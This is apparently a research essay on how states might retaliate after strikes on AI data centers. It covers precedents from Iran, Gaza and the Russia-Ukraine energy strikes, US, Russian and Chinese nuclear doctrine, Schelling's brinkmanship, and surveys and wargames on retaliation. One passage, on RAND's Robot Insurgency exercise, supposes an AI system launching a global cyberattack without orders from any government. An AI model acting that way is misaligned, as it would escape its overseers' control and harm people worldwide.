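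The episode is the closest precedent for a strike that destroys expensive American machines and kills no one. It suggests that Trump gave more weight to lives than to the price of the drone. But an AI data center can cost hundreds of times as much, and a leader who saw it as the basis of the country's future power might accept casualties that Trump would not accept in 2019.

### Hackers in Gaza, May 2019

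In early May 2019 Israel answered an attempted cyberattack with a physical strike. Its armed forces said they had blocked the attack, which they attributed to Hamas, and then bombed the building in Gaza where the hackers worked. They did not say what the hackers had tried to damage.

Israel clearly raised the level of violence by using a bomb to answer a failed cyberattack that had caused no reported injuries. But the strike made little difference to the wider fighting. Palestinian groups fired nearly 700 rockets that weekend, Israel hit about 350 targets, and four Israeli civilians and about 25 Palestinians died before mediators arranged a truce on 6 May.

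The truce doesn't prove that the bombing calmed matters, though Lawfare's analysis treated the strike as de-escalatory in its setting. Israel had already blocked the cyberattack, but destroying the hackers' workplace could have prevented later ones. In Lindsay and Gartzke's terms, the bombing served winning more than warning. A state that bombed a foreign hacking unit in peacetime after a failed cyberattack on a data center would take a far greater risk, because it would be the first to use armed force.

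### Refineries for power stations

The largest current exchange of strikes on different kinds of target is over energy. Russia has tried to deprive Ukrainian civilians of electricity, heat and running water, which Ukrainian officials call "weaponising winter". In autumn 2026 it stepped up these attacks while Ukraine was short of American Patriot interceptors, which the war with Iran had depleted. Ukraine answered with waves of drones against Russian oil refineries, causing a severe fuel crisis. It also hit warehouses belonging to Russia's biggest online retailers, Wildberries and Ozon, and in October it began hitting data centers.

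Refineries and power stations are both energy targets, but striking refineries in return for attacks on power stations is not a close match. The attacks on power stations left Ukrainians cold and in the dark, while the strikes on refineries left Russian drivers without fuel and reduced what the refineries could produce for sale. As the theory predicts, Ukraine chose a target that its drones could reach and whose loss would hurt Russia.

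The exchange widened the war. By autumn it was causing hardship for civilians in both countries, and Russia was attacking the Ukrainian grid more heavily than before. The refinery strikes did not deter these attacks, but they may not have caused the increase either. Russia had other reasons to step up its attacks, since winter was approaching and Ukraine's air defenses were thin.

They also strained Ukraine's relations with the United States, its most powerful backer. Trump blamed them for record diesel prices there, although the American-led war in Iran had driven up energy prices around the world. He spent weeks urging Zelensky to stop. On 9 October he agreed to buy diesel from Russia, and the next day he said it was time for Ukraine to get a new president.

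Morgan and colleagues compare ways to protect satellites by scoring each option on effectiveness, feasibility, escalation risk and political cost, which they define as world opinion. By those measures, attacking refineries was effective and feasible for Ukraine but carried a high political cost, because oil trades on a world market and a shortage in Russia can raise prices for Ukraine's allies. Attacking data centers largely avoids this drawback. It hurt Yandex's customers in Armenia and Kazakhstan but did not affect American drivers.

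This may have made data centers more attractive targets for Ukraine in October. But Zelensky did not give it as a reason, and he already had a reason to strike them because Russia had attacked Ukrainian data centers.

### Two energy ceasefires

On 14 September Trump announced, without giving details, that Russia and Ukraine had agreed not to hit each other's energy facilities. He had criticised Ukraine for attacking refineries only the day before, according to RFE/RL's *Trump Says Russia, Ukraine Agree To Halt Strikes On Energy Targets*. Zelensky said Ukraine would comply if Russia did, but no halt followed.

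In an interview broadcast on 11 October, Zelensky offered to stop hitting refineries if Russia stopped attacking the Ukrainian energy system. Later that day Trump posted that the two countries had agreed to an "energy ceasefire", effective immediately. Again he published no terms. Russia did not immediately comment. Zelensky welcomed the news and said Ukraine was ready to refrain from striking Russian energy infrastructure and counted on Russia to do the same.

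Russia attacked a power plant in Kharkiv that same evening, and Zelensky's office confirmed that the attack came after Trump's post. In early December, the Russian Defense Ministry was still announcing hits on electrical substations. So the second announcement did not protect Ukraine's power supply either. Because Zelensky's promise depended on Russian restraint, he could reasonably consider himself free of it.

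The failure is weak evidence of whether both governments would have kept a real agreement. A working ceasefire would have needed a list of protected sites, a starting time both armies accepted, and a way to deal with violations. Putin may not even have agreed to anything before Trump posted.

Neither announcement mentioned data centers, and both sides kept striking them after the second one. A data center uses electricity but doesn't supply it, so the ordinary meaning of "energy infrastructure" would exclude it. The boundary would still cause disputes, because a missile aimed at the substation that feeds a data center would break an energy ceasefire and one aimed at the servers next door would not, even though either could stop the computers.

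A ceasefire of this kind might even push attacks towards data centers, because both sides would keep their drones and look for targets the agreement didn't cover. Lindsay and Gartzke describe similar behaviour in states that work around a successful threat. Russia's regular strikes on Ukrainian data centers began nine days after the September announcement, but the timing is probably a coincidence. The announcement had not restrained Russia's attacks on the power grid, so Russia had no ceasefire to work around.

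Zelensky's offer shows that two states striking different kinds of targets can still have an obvious place to stop, if one name covers everything they would spare. "Energy" covered both Russian refineries and Ukrainian power stations, so he could propose that both sides stop attacking them without working out how much electricity was worth how much fuel. To protect data centers as well, the two governments would have to name them separately or agree on a broader term, such as "civilian infrastructure". They would immediately argue over what the broader term covered, because Russia's Defense Ministry maintains that the Ukrainian data centers Russia attacks serve the armed forces.

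## Would a strike on data centers bring a nuclear threat?

A government that has lost its data centers and fears further attacks might threaten to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia and China have each published a policy on when they would consider using such weapons. None of these policies mentions data centers, so whether a strike on them would bring a nuclear threat depends on how leaders interpret terms such as "infrastructure" and "critical threat".

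### What American policy covers

The first Trump administration said in the U.S. Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2018) that it would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples were attacks on the civilian population or infrastructure of the United States, its allies or its partners, and attacks on nuclear forces or on the systems that command them and warn of incoming missiles. The administration left the list incomplete to keep some ambiguity about what might bring a nuclear response.

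A commercial AI data center is civilian infrastructure, so this wording can cover one. The word "partner" could extend it to an American-owned site in the Emirates. But the attack must also be significant and strategic, and the circumstances must be extreme. Losing the New Carlisle site would cost roughly $45 billion, but the country would still have its other large sites, its electricity and its armed forces. An attack that destroyed most American compute along with the power grid would come much closer to meeting those conditions, mainly because of the harm a long blackout would do to people.

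The Biden administration narrowed the language in the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, which refers to "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks" and a "very high bar" for nuclear use, without repeating the 2018 examples. Richard Johnson, a Pentagon official, said the review intentionally left the narrow range undefined, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Officials Explain Biden's Shift on Nuclear Policy*. The administration had considered promising never to use nuclear weapons first, but decided against it because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic-level damage. An attack on a data center is therefore less likely to qualify under the 2022 wording, though it still could.

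The second Trump administration has not published a review of its own. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that there would be no formal one and called the first-term policy on nuclear use "very good", according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*. In August he and Admiral Richard Correll, who commands American nuclear forces, said the policy would not change. The Arms Control Association (2026) takes this to mean that the United States would still consider using nuclear weapons first in an emergency, in response to a non-nuclear strategic attack. Colby's praise suggests officials would consult the 2018 examples, even though the 2022 document is more recent.

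Whether the United States would make a nuclear threat also depends on who attacked. In both reviews, it promises not to use or threaten nuclear weapons against states that have none and comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran's compliance is in dispute, but the 2022 review says that the United States relies on its non-nuclear superiority to deter Iranian aggression in the region as long as Iran has no nuclear weapons. Under that policy, Iran's strikes on Amazon's sites would not have called for a nuclear threat.

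### What Russian doctrine covers

Russia's doctrine is more detailed. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) lists five conditions that make nuclear use possible. One concerns attacks on critically important state or military infrastructure, but only if disabling it "would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces". Yandex's supercomputers are not known to have had any role in such a response. The ministry's English text refers to "actions" against the infrastructure, while a translation from the US Naval War College, the Russia Maritime Studies Institute's *Fundamentals of the State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2024), refers to "a strike". "Actions" covers a cyberattack more easily, but both versions tie the condition to the nuclear forces.

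Russia's doctrine also allows nuclear use in response to conventional aggression that creates a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. This is a lower threshold than in the 2020 doctrine, which required a threat to "the very existence of the state", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*. Destroying a data center takes no territory and removes no government. An official could stretch the text by citing Russia's policy of "digital sovereignty", but the loss of a few companies' servers would still be a weak example of a critical threat.

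Two other conditions do not depend on the target at all. Russia may consider nuclear use when it has reliable information that ballistic missiles are heading for its territory, or that a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones has crossed its border. A large enough drone raid on a data center would meet the second of these conditions, and so would the same raid on a warehouse. (The remaining condition is an attack with nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction.)

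Russia's doctrine does not oblige it to act when a condition for nuclear use is met. Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, made this point in a law journal article on 23 November 2026. According to a summary on the Ukrainian site vlasti.net, he wrote that Ukraine and the West had already created situations in which the doctrine allowed nuclear use, but that Moscow had seen no direct need for it. Kommersant likewise reports him as writing that Russia had never decided to use nuclear weapons in the war because it had not been necessary.

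Medvedev also read the doctrine loosely. As quoted by the state broadcaster Vesti, he wrote that it in effect permits a preventive nuclear strike when an enemy threatens Russia's existence or does it "unacceptable damage". In the doctrine, that phrase describes what Russia must be able to do to an enemy and does not appear among the conditions for nuclear use. He also mentioned mass conventional attacks that could cause industrial, ecological or social disasters. The doctrine lists such disasters among the dangers that nuclear deterrence is supposed to counter, not among the conditions for nuclear use. If "unacceptable damage" were enough, the government could apply it to almost any expensive loss, including a data center. Medvedev did add that a response would depend on the damage and on proportionality, according to Open Magazine's *Dmitry Medvedev Says Ukraine, NATO Actions Have Prompted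 Russia to Consider Nuclear* (2026).

The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, interprets the article as an attempt to frighten Western governments into making Ukraine stop its drone and missile strikes, according to a summary on vlasti.net. However, Kremlin spokesman Peskov had said on 1 October that Russia did not intend to use nuclear weapons against European countries because this would contradict its doctrine, Vedomosti reported.

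Starchak (2024) argues in *Is Russia's Nuclear Doctrine Worth the Paper It's Written On?* that Russia's red lines are only really visible on the battlefield. By that test, the loss of the Yandex sites did not cross a red line, since Russia kept to conventional weapons. The doctrine also lets the president make a formal threat by informing other states that Russia is ready to use nuclear weapons, but Putin is not known to have done so over data centers.

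### What China's pledge covers

Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first at any time or under any circumstances. Taken literally, this promise rules out a nuclear response to any conventional attack or cyberattack on a data center, however damaging. China also could not openly threaten such a response without abandoning or contradicting its policy.

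Other governments cannot verify China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Sugden gives two reasons to doubt it in *Nuclear Operations and Counter-Homeland Conventional Warfare*. China has not disclosed what it would do if American conventional weapons hit its nuclear forces or the systems that support them. Its concept of "active defense" also allows it to strike once it determines that an adversary is inclined to attack, and still consider itself on the defensive.

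Neither doubt applies much to commercial AI sites. The first would matter if a data center helped run China's nuclear forces, and the second if Chinese leaders took the destruction of a data center as the start of a much larger attack.

### Why a threat would be hard to believe

A nuclear threat works only if the attacker thinks the victim might carry it out. When a draft of the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review leaked, Perkovich (2018) argued in *Really?* that answering an attack on infrastructure with nuclear weapons would be self-defeating. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for up to six hours. Perkovich asked readers to imagine that all of Ukraine had lost power for weeks, and that Ukraine had nuclear weapons. He thought no sane person in Washington would have advised Ukraine to use them, because Russia would have answered with its own.

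The case against a nuclear response is stronger for data centers than for a power grid. Weeks without electricity and water can kill many people, while the loss of an AI site mostly destroys property. The victim also keeps its armed forces, so it has plenty of non-nuclear ways to hurt the attacker. A president who started a nuclear exchange over chips and buildings would risk cities that are worth far more and that the attacker had not touched.

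Perkovich added that a country with superior conventional and cyber forces should want a high nuclear threshold, because it does better in wars that stay non-nuclear. If the United States justified nuclear first use over damaged infrastructure, it would invite others to do the same. This reasoning applies less to a state with weaker conventional forces, which may want rivals to believe its threshold is low. Perkovich also doubted that a nuclear strike in response to a cyberattack could meet the legal requirements of necessity and proportionality.

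Even the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review says that in some circumstances "the threat of a nuclear response may not be credible". It says the United States could rely less on nuclear weapons in these cases if other means are available.

Fear of retaliation may not be the only reason leaders avoid using nuclear weapons. Nuclear powers have fought many opponents that had no nuclear weapons, yet none has used one in war since 1945. Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist whose work Sugden summarises, concludes that a "nuclear taboo", a shared belief that using these weapons is wrong, explains this record better than deterrence does. If she is right, a nuclear threat over data centers would be hard to believe even if the attacker had no nuclear weapons.

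The Pentagon is trying to make its nuclear threats more credible. Colby wants "rationally employable, limited options", Liang (2026) reports in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*. Colby argued that political leaders who had only large strategic options might refuse to use them. Liang takes "limited options" to mean more tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges and smaller yields. Correll told reporters that the aim was to give the president "decision space for any conceivable escalation scenario", according to Breaking Defense (2026).

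Threatening to use one small nuclear weapon against a target such as a remote air base would be less obviously suicidal than threatening to destroy a city. But it would still mean crossing the line between conventional and nuclear war, which is the clearest limit on escalation. In 2018 the U.S. Department of Defense said Russia was mistaken to expect that a limited nuclear strike would make the West back down. In 2022 it wrote that any nuclear use would change the nature of a conflict and could lead to uncontrolled escalation. An American president considering a limited nuclear strike to avenge a data center would have to explain why another country would respond to such a strike by backing down if the United States would not.

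### Schelling's reply

Schelling thought that a state could gain something from nuclear weapons without convincing anyone that it would fire them on purpose. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described "the threat that leaves something to chance". The state takes steps that make nuclear war more likely, such as dispersing its bombers or sending forces into close contact with the enemy's, and leaves it to the enemy to reduce the danger by backing down. Once forces are on alert, a false alarm, a collision or an officer's misjudgement could start a war that neither government chose.

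Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* compares nuclear brinkmanship to two climbers roped together near a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because he would die too. But one can move towards the edge, where the ground is loose and either might slip, and frighten the other into giving way.

A simple calculation shows why this threat is easier to believe. Suppose each side would lose 1,000 units in a nuclear war, and the victim would gain five units by stopping further attacks on its data centers. The attacker would dismiss a threat of deliberate nuclear attack, because the victim would lose 1,000 units to gain five. Putting forces on alert, however, might create a 0.3% chance of war. The victim's expected loss is then three units, which it could rationally accept to gain five. The attacker faces the same expected loss, so it should stop if it values further strikes at only two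 units.

The method favours whichever side cares more about the dispute. It also becomes more dangerous with repetition, since ten such steps would carry a combined risk of war of about 3%, or an expected loss of roughly 30 units, six times what the victim had at stake. In a real crisis, nobody knows whether an alert adds a 0.3% or a 3% chance of war.

A government could therefore make a believable nuclear threat over data centers, but only a small one, because the stakes would justify only a small risk. The threat would make more sense if the attacker had already destroyed several sites and seemed about to move on to the power grid or cities. A government can also give a vague warning or visibly change its nuclear readiness without promising anything, so it wouldn't embarrass itself if it did nothing more.

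### When lost compute could look existential

The arguments against a nuclear threat depend on the victim having lost only property. Its leaders might believe they had lost more than that if the attacker was close to building artificial superintelligence (ASI). They might expect the ASI to produce weapons or defenses that would make their nuclear forces useless, and the strike would have destroyed the compute that gave them their best chance of keeping up. On this view, the state's deterrent works today but soon won't, so the state should threaten nuclear war while the threat is still credible.

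*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) warns that the fear behind the MAIM proposal, that a rival's AI will let it dominate everyone else, is also an incentive for preventive war. The incentive is stronger when the rival cannot credibly promise not to use its advantage. A state that had just suffered an attack on its data centers would have little reason to trust such a promise.

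This reasoning would justify a nuclear threat only if several things were true. First, the attacker's AI would have to be able to overcome a nuclear arsenal, or the victim's leaders would have to think it could. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, doubts that even an early superintelligence could. Governments can keep nuclear command systems completely disconnected from outside networks, and an attempt to disable every launcher at once would probably miss some, which could leave dozens of warheads for retaliation. If the victim's leaders agree, they can still deter an invasion even if they lose the AI race, so they don't need to risk nuclear war now.

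They would also need to recognise the danger in advance. Delaney estimates about a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed ASI. But he notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that current methods will lead to superintelligence. He also thinks there is no definite point at which a rival's project becomes an existential threat, whereas a nuclear attack is a distinct event everyone can recognise.

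The lost compute must also have been decisive. If the victim was already years behind, as Russia was in October, the attack was not why it lost the race. If it was close but could rent chips from an ally, rebuild in time or steal the finished model, the attack would only delay it. The victim must also have no better way to slow the attacker down. Striking the attacker's data centers in return would restore parity with far less danger, so a nuclear threat would look attractive only if those data centers were buried or spread so widely that conventional weapons could not destroy enough of them.

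Finally, the threat must be able to achieve something. The victim would presumably demand that the attacker stop training its most advanced models, and would need a way to check that the attacker had stopped. Otherwise, the attacker could agree, continue in secret, and a few months later have the advantage that the victim feared.

All of this is unlikely to be true at once. But leaders act on what they expect, so mistaken beliefs would be enough to produce the threat. Such beliefs would also change how leaders interpret their own policies. A rival about to gain world dominance is a plausible danger to an American "vital interest" and to Russian sovereignty, even if the destruction of a data center is not. China's no-first-use pledge would be under the most strain in this situation.

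The stakes in Schelling's calculation would also change. If the victim valued its independence at 500 units instead of five, it could accept a much higher risk of war. The attacker might do the same if it thought the prize was equally large, and two governments both willing to run a 10% risk have a real chance of ending up in a nuclear war.

### Missiles heading for a nuclear power's homeland

A limited exchange could also turn nuclear even if neither government threatened it. In a 2021 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, Sugden examined what might happen if the United States, Russia or China struck another's homeland with conventional weapons. He considered the probability low but not zero. During the Cold War, the superpowers prepared to use conventional forces mostly outside their own territories, for example in central Europe. Russia now has conventional cruise missiles that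 can reach the continental United States from submarines and bombers, and China has been extending the range of its own weapons.

A missile fired at a data center in Indiana or Inner Mongolia crosses the territorial firebreak, but the two sides may disagree about the significance of that. Sugden draws on the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, who distinguish a firebreak based on means from one based on effects. A government that focuses on means will see that the weapon was conventional, while one that focuses on effects will look at the damage and might consider a devastating conventional attack as serious as a small nuclear one.

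The victim's officers may have to judge an attack before they know its target or whether it is nuclear. Warning systems can detect missiles in flight but cannot identify the type of warhead, and the target may be unclear until late in the flight. Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile carries a conventional warhead, but it has a nuclear version, the Kh-102. An American officer who saw a group of them approaching would have to guess which they were. Russian doctrine makes the launch itself a condition for possible nuclear use, so a Russian officer's guess about incoming missiles would matter at least as much.

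Sugden expects that governments might respect the line between conventional and nuclear war at first but lose confidence in it as a war dragged on. He also thinks a state would be most tempted to strike its enemy's homeland when it faced a stalemate and the prospect of a long war. A single missile strike on a data center is therefore less dangerous than months of such strikes during a war that neither side is winning.

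There is some evidence that conventional strikes on a nuclear power's territory need not lead to nuclear use. Ukraine has been hitting targets in Russia for years. In May 2025 India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fired missiles and drones at each other's territory for four days and then agreed to a ceasefire. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and the fighting between India and Pakistan was very short, so neither case is much evidence of how a long exchange between the United States and China would go.

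### Computers that also serve nuclear command

The other unintended route to a nuclear threat is through command and control, the sensors, communications and computers that leaders use to detect an attack and give orders to their forces. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, analysed the danger in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). Many of these systems serve both nuclear and conventional operations. An American early-warning satellite, for instance, can detect a nuclear missile aimed at the United States and also help intercept a conventional missile in a regional war. If an enemy attacked the satellite to win the regional war, Washington might conclude that the enemy was blinding it before a nuclear strike.

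Acton described three ways this could lead to nuclear use. The victim could misread the attack as preparation for a nuclear one. It could fear losing the ability to limit the damage of a nuclear war, for example by finding and destroying the enemy's mobile missiles, and feel it had to act while it still could. Or it could fear losing control of its own nuclear forces. This last danger would restore the pressure to shoot first, which was absent when only the victim's data centers were at risk.

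It is not publicly known whether any large AI data center supports nuclear command, and states have good reasons to keep the two apart. The risk of a nuclear threat would grow if armed forces began to use commercial sites to analyse warning data, plan nuclear operations or carry military communications. A strike on a power station or cable junction that a data center shares with a nearby military headquarters might also cut off the headquarters.

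The attacker might not know about these connections, and the cloud company might not either. Secrecy protects a military system against deliberate attack but makes an accidental one more likely. The U.S. Department of Defense acknowledged a version of this problem in 2022, when it told American planners to avoid unknowingly crossing "a misunderstood or ambiguous threshold for adversary nuclear use".

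American and Russian policies are most explicit about attacks on nuclear command, while China's policy on such attacks is the hardest to predict. Striking a small server hall that processes missile warnings could therefore be far more dangerous than striking the world's largest AI training site.

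## What do wargames and surveys show about how people choose to retaliate?

Official policies leave a few leaders to decide how to respond to an attack, and researchers can rarely watch them do it. Researchers instead study how members of the public and wargame players respond to hypothetical attacks. In a survey experiment, they give randomly assigned groups different versions of a story and compare the answers, so any difference should come from the detail that changed. In a wargame, people play officials and choose a response as a crisis unfolds.

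No published survey or controlled wargame appears to have tested how people would respond to the destruction of an AI data center. The closest studies concern power plants, railways and nuclear command systems. They still offer some evidence on whether people retaliate with the same kind of weapon used against them, whether deaths influence them more than lost money, and whether they stop short of using nuclear weapons.

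### The same damage from a different weapon

In a 2019 study in the *Journal of Cybersecurity*, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether Americans care how an attack is made or only how much harm it does. They recruited almost 1,100 US citizens through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had each person read about one attack on critical American infrastructure. Schneider's *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (2018) lists nine versions, all set at a power plant. The attackers used hacking, conventional weapons or a nuclear weapon, and the result was economic harm, loss of life or nuclear fallout.

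When the attack killed thousands of people, 42% of respondents supported air strikes in return if the attackers had used hacking, 55% if they had used conventional weapons and 62% if they had used a nuclear weapon. The 13-point gap between hacking and conventional weapons suggests that many people judge an attack by its means as well as its effects. If the nine groups were equal in size, each had only about 120 people, so the seven-point gap between conventional and nuclear weapons could easily have arisen by chance.

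Kreps and Schneider suggest several reasons why respondents were reluctant to use force after a cyberattack. Respondents may have been unable to imagine hackers killing thousands, because no cyberattack had yet done so. Hackers are also harder to identify than an air force, and deaths from a failed water supply would come days later, without an explosion to frighten people. Most of these reasons would also apply to a corrupted training run. A government whose AI project had been sabotaged by hackers would probably face less public pressure to use force than one whose data center had been hit by a missile, even if both lost the same amount of work.

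Willingness to launch air strikes measures how much force people will accept, but it is weak evidence of whether they want the reply to resemble the attack. Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave tested this more directly in an experiment summarised in The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022). They described hypothetical cyberattacks to Americans and varied several features at once, including the attacker, the economic damage and the casualties. Respondents generally supported retaliation in kind, but they accepted harsher replies as the damage and casualties rose. They were also harsher towards terrorist groups and state agencies than towards individuals or civilian hackers.

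"In kind" here means answering one cyberattack with another, which matches the weapon but not necessarily the target. A person who wants to hack back might have in mind the attacker's banks, power stations or data centers. So the result supports Schelling's observation that people like to keep things in the same currency, but it doesn't show that they would choose to strike the same class of target.

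The Washington Post reports that many of Kreps and Schneider's respondents would not endorse even digital retaliation for a cyberattack that did as much damage as an air strike. They often feared that the United States would suffer more in a long exchange because it depends more on the internet than its adversaries do. American strategists make the same argument about satellites. If the public applied this argument to data centers, it might oppose striking an adversary's data centers in return.

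### Deaths and money

A strike on a data center may kill nobody, so it matters whether people retaliate mainly for deaths or for losses of any kind. Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, tested this in October 2018 on 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel. Four groups each watched a different version of a fictional but professionally produced television report about a terrorist attack on a railway, and a fifth group watched no report. In two versions, a train derailed, killing seven passengers and critically injuring ten. In the other two, the attackers stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. The researchers attributed each outcome to a cyberattack in one version and a conventional attack in the other.

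Respondents then rated their support for several kinds of retaliation from 1 to 6. The researchers combined the answers on cyber strikes and missile strikes, against military or civilian targets, into one score. The cyberattack that only stole money drew the least support for retaliation, about 0.4 points below the deadly conventional attack. The deadly cyberattack drew roughly as much support as the deadly conventional one. The researchers call this a "lethality threshold", meaning that once a cyberattack kills someone, people respond to it as they would to a conventional attack that did the same.

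That conflicts with Kreps and Schneider's finding that respondents still distinguished hackers from bombers after thousands of deaths. The results may differ because Kreps and Schneider's figures are for air strikes alone, while Shandler and colleagues combined cyber and missile strikes. Their measure gave the same score to someone who wanted to answer hacking with hacking and someone who wanted to answer it with missiles. They also described every attack as terrorism, which may have made people angrier about the cyber version.

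There are other reasons to be cautious about the threshold. Most of the effect came from the British and Israeli respondents, while Americans' support for retaliation did not vary with the type of attack. Support also rose by 0.2 to 0.3 points with each step to the right on a seven-point political scale, so two respondents two steps apart differed by at least as much as the average gap in support between the mildest and deadliest attacks.

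The people who watched no report supported retaliation about as strongly as those who watched a report of a deadly attack. Shandler and colleagues suspected that this group had imagined the worst, and a follow-up with 737 people supported this explanation. If officials announce an attack on a data center and give no details, the public may picture something much worse than an empty building on fire.

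In the study, anger also explained support for retaliation better than anxiety or a sense of threat did. The estimated effect through anger was small, about 0.1 points on the six-point scale. The estimate came from comparing viewers with the group that had watched nothing, and because people in that group tended to imagine a massacre, this result is harder to interpret too.

In *Assessing the public's threshold for war over cybersecurity*, Kreps and Das (2017) likewise found that American deaths sharply raised support for air strikes after a cyberattack. President Trump's decision to cancel air strikes on Iran after it shot down an American drone in June 2019 fits this pattern. If a strike destroyed an empty data center, the public might therefore not support retaliation that killed many people.

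But these results don't show that lives always outweigh money, because the railway study involved such small sums. Replacing the site at New Carlisle would cost roughly a thousand times as much as the credit card theft. Leal and Musgrave found that economic damage also pushed people towards harsher responses, but nobody has measured how strong that effect is when the damage is tens of billions of dollars, or when the public believes the country has lost its lead in AI.

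### Doubt about who did it

A state can seldom hide a missile strike on a data center for long, but it may hope to tamper with a training run without ever being found out. In *Responding to Uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) tested how such secrecy affects support for retaliation. Their survey experiment varied whether an attack was cyber or kinetic, how much harm it did, how certain officials were about the culprit, and how long they took to name one. They found that covertness, meaning the uncertainty and delay in naming the attacker, affected support for retaliation more than the weapon or the harm did.

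If that is right, part of the apparent preference for matching the weapon may be a reaction to doubt about who attacked. People reading about a cyberattack may hold back because they assume officials are guessing who was responsible. A cyberattack that the attacker openly admitted might provoke them much more. In that case, the step on the MAIM ladder from covert sabotage to overt cyberattacks would be a large one.

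In *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024) also found that people supported retaliation less when attribution was less certain. They gave 2,025 Americans a series of choices between economic, diplomatic and military responses to cyberattacks. How certain people needed to be depended on the suspect and on their own political party. If the US government accused China of sabotaging an AI lab, voters might therefore support retaliation on weaker evidence than they would need to punish an ally.

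*Denying the Obvious* reports experiments in which an attacker's denial lowered public demand for escalation even when the denial was implausible. Earlier work by the political scientists Pischedda and Cheon had found no such effect. Sukin and Hedgecock argue in a later article that deniable attacks make retaliation more likely but milder. Their claim and the finding in *Denying the Obvious* could both hold if people want a response to a sabotaged data center but will settle for sanctions or a quiet cyberattack.

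Players acting as senior officials also hesitated when they did not know whom to blame. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise in which a simulated National Security Council advised the president after a global cyberattack. The players' views on who was behind the attack shaped the responses they considered. Their problem was harder than in the usual cyber exercise because an AI system might have acted without orders from any government, in which case there might be no state to retaliate against.

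### The cyber option in crisis games

States can also retaliate with cyberattacks. In *What do we know about cyber escalation?*, Jensen and Valeriano (2019) used crisis simulations and surveys to examine whether cyber operations push states towards military force, and concluded that they instead offer a way out of escalation. A later chapter on the simulations, *Deescalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology*, found that players more often chose cyber options to calm a crisis. A leader who must be seen to respond can order a cyberattack instead of a missile strike. The American reply to Iran in 2019 followed this pattern.

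The finding suggests that a government with a good cyber force might answer a missile strike on its data center by hacking the attacker. It is less clear whether this would satisfy the victim, because the hack might only interrupt a network for a few days, which would not match the loss of a building. Schneider adds that wargames had produced no evidence that cyber operations work well as signals, partly because the other side struggles to connect the effect it sees with its cause.

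Although the simulations found that cyber operations can offer a way out of a crisis, the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* warns policymakers against relying on them. No two nuclear-armed equals have yet used cyber operations against each other in a military crisis. The essay argues that academic research provides no basis for confidence that such operations would calm a crisis, or even avoid making it worse. This objection is serious for data centers because the likeliest rivals in an AI race are the United States and China, both nuclear-armed.

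### Does the nuclear line hold?

Kreps and Schneider's respondents mostly rejected nuclear retaliation for a cyberattack as excessive, even though the scenarios included mass deaths. If they would not support it after an attack on a power plant, the American public is unlikely to support it for the loss of chips alone. Kreps and Schneider argue that this reluctance also weakens the threat of nuclear retaliation, because rivals can see it in opinion polls.

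In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a wargame in which 580 players made decisions in teams. Each team's side might have a cyber weakness in its own nuclear command system, a means of breaking into the enemy's, or both. Fear about such weaknesses gave players no immediate incentive to fire nuclear weapons early, although theorists had worried that a government unsure whether its weapons would work might do so. The researchers saw more danger in overconfidence, because players who trusted their ability to disable the enemy's command system were tempted to attack its nuclear forces.

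This result is moderately reassuring for cases where a data center supports nuclear command, because losing the center might not frighten leaders into immediate nuclear use. But the players were responding to a possible cyber weakness, and leaders would find it much harder to dismiss a missile strike that had just destroyed part of the system as a technical fault. The result also gives the attacker a reason for caution, because a state that had disabled its rival's computers might expect too much from its next strike.

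People's reluctance to use nuclear weapons seems to weaken when the alternative is many deaths. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans. The more American soldiers were expected to die without a nuclear strike, the more willing opponents of nuclear weapons became to accept one. Some people appalled by a nuclear strike that would kill thousands of civilians came to support it as a "lesser evil" when the alternative was an attack that would kill millions. People with strong punitive attitudes were especially open to nuclear strikes.

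The questions differed, which helps reconcile these results with the earlier ones. Kreps and Schneider asked about revenge for an attack that had already happened, while the "lesser evil" question presents nuclear use as a way to avoid something worse. Retaliation for a destroyed data center fits the first description. But a government that believed its rival was months away from an unbeatable superintelligence could present one limited nuclear strike as a lesser evil than losing the country's independence. No survey has put that choice to the public, but the 2026 experiments suggest that presenting it this way could change many people's answers.

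Nuclear crisis games between AI models, such as those in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), cannot settle how people would choose.

### Games about an AI race

Recent exercises on AI have usually not included an attack on compute. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs of a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots, in which players advised the American president on reports that China had begun a $200 billion program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly human-level AI, within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company asked for government support because it had crossed a threshold that it considered AGI, but nobody had struck a data center.

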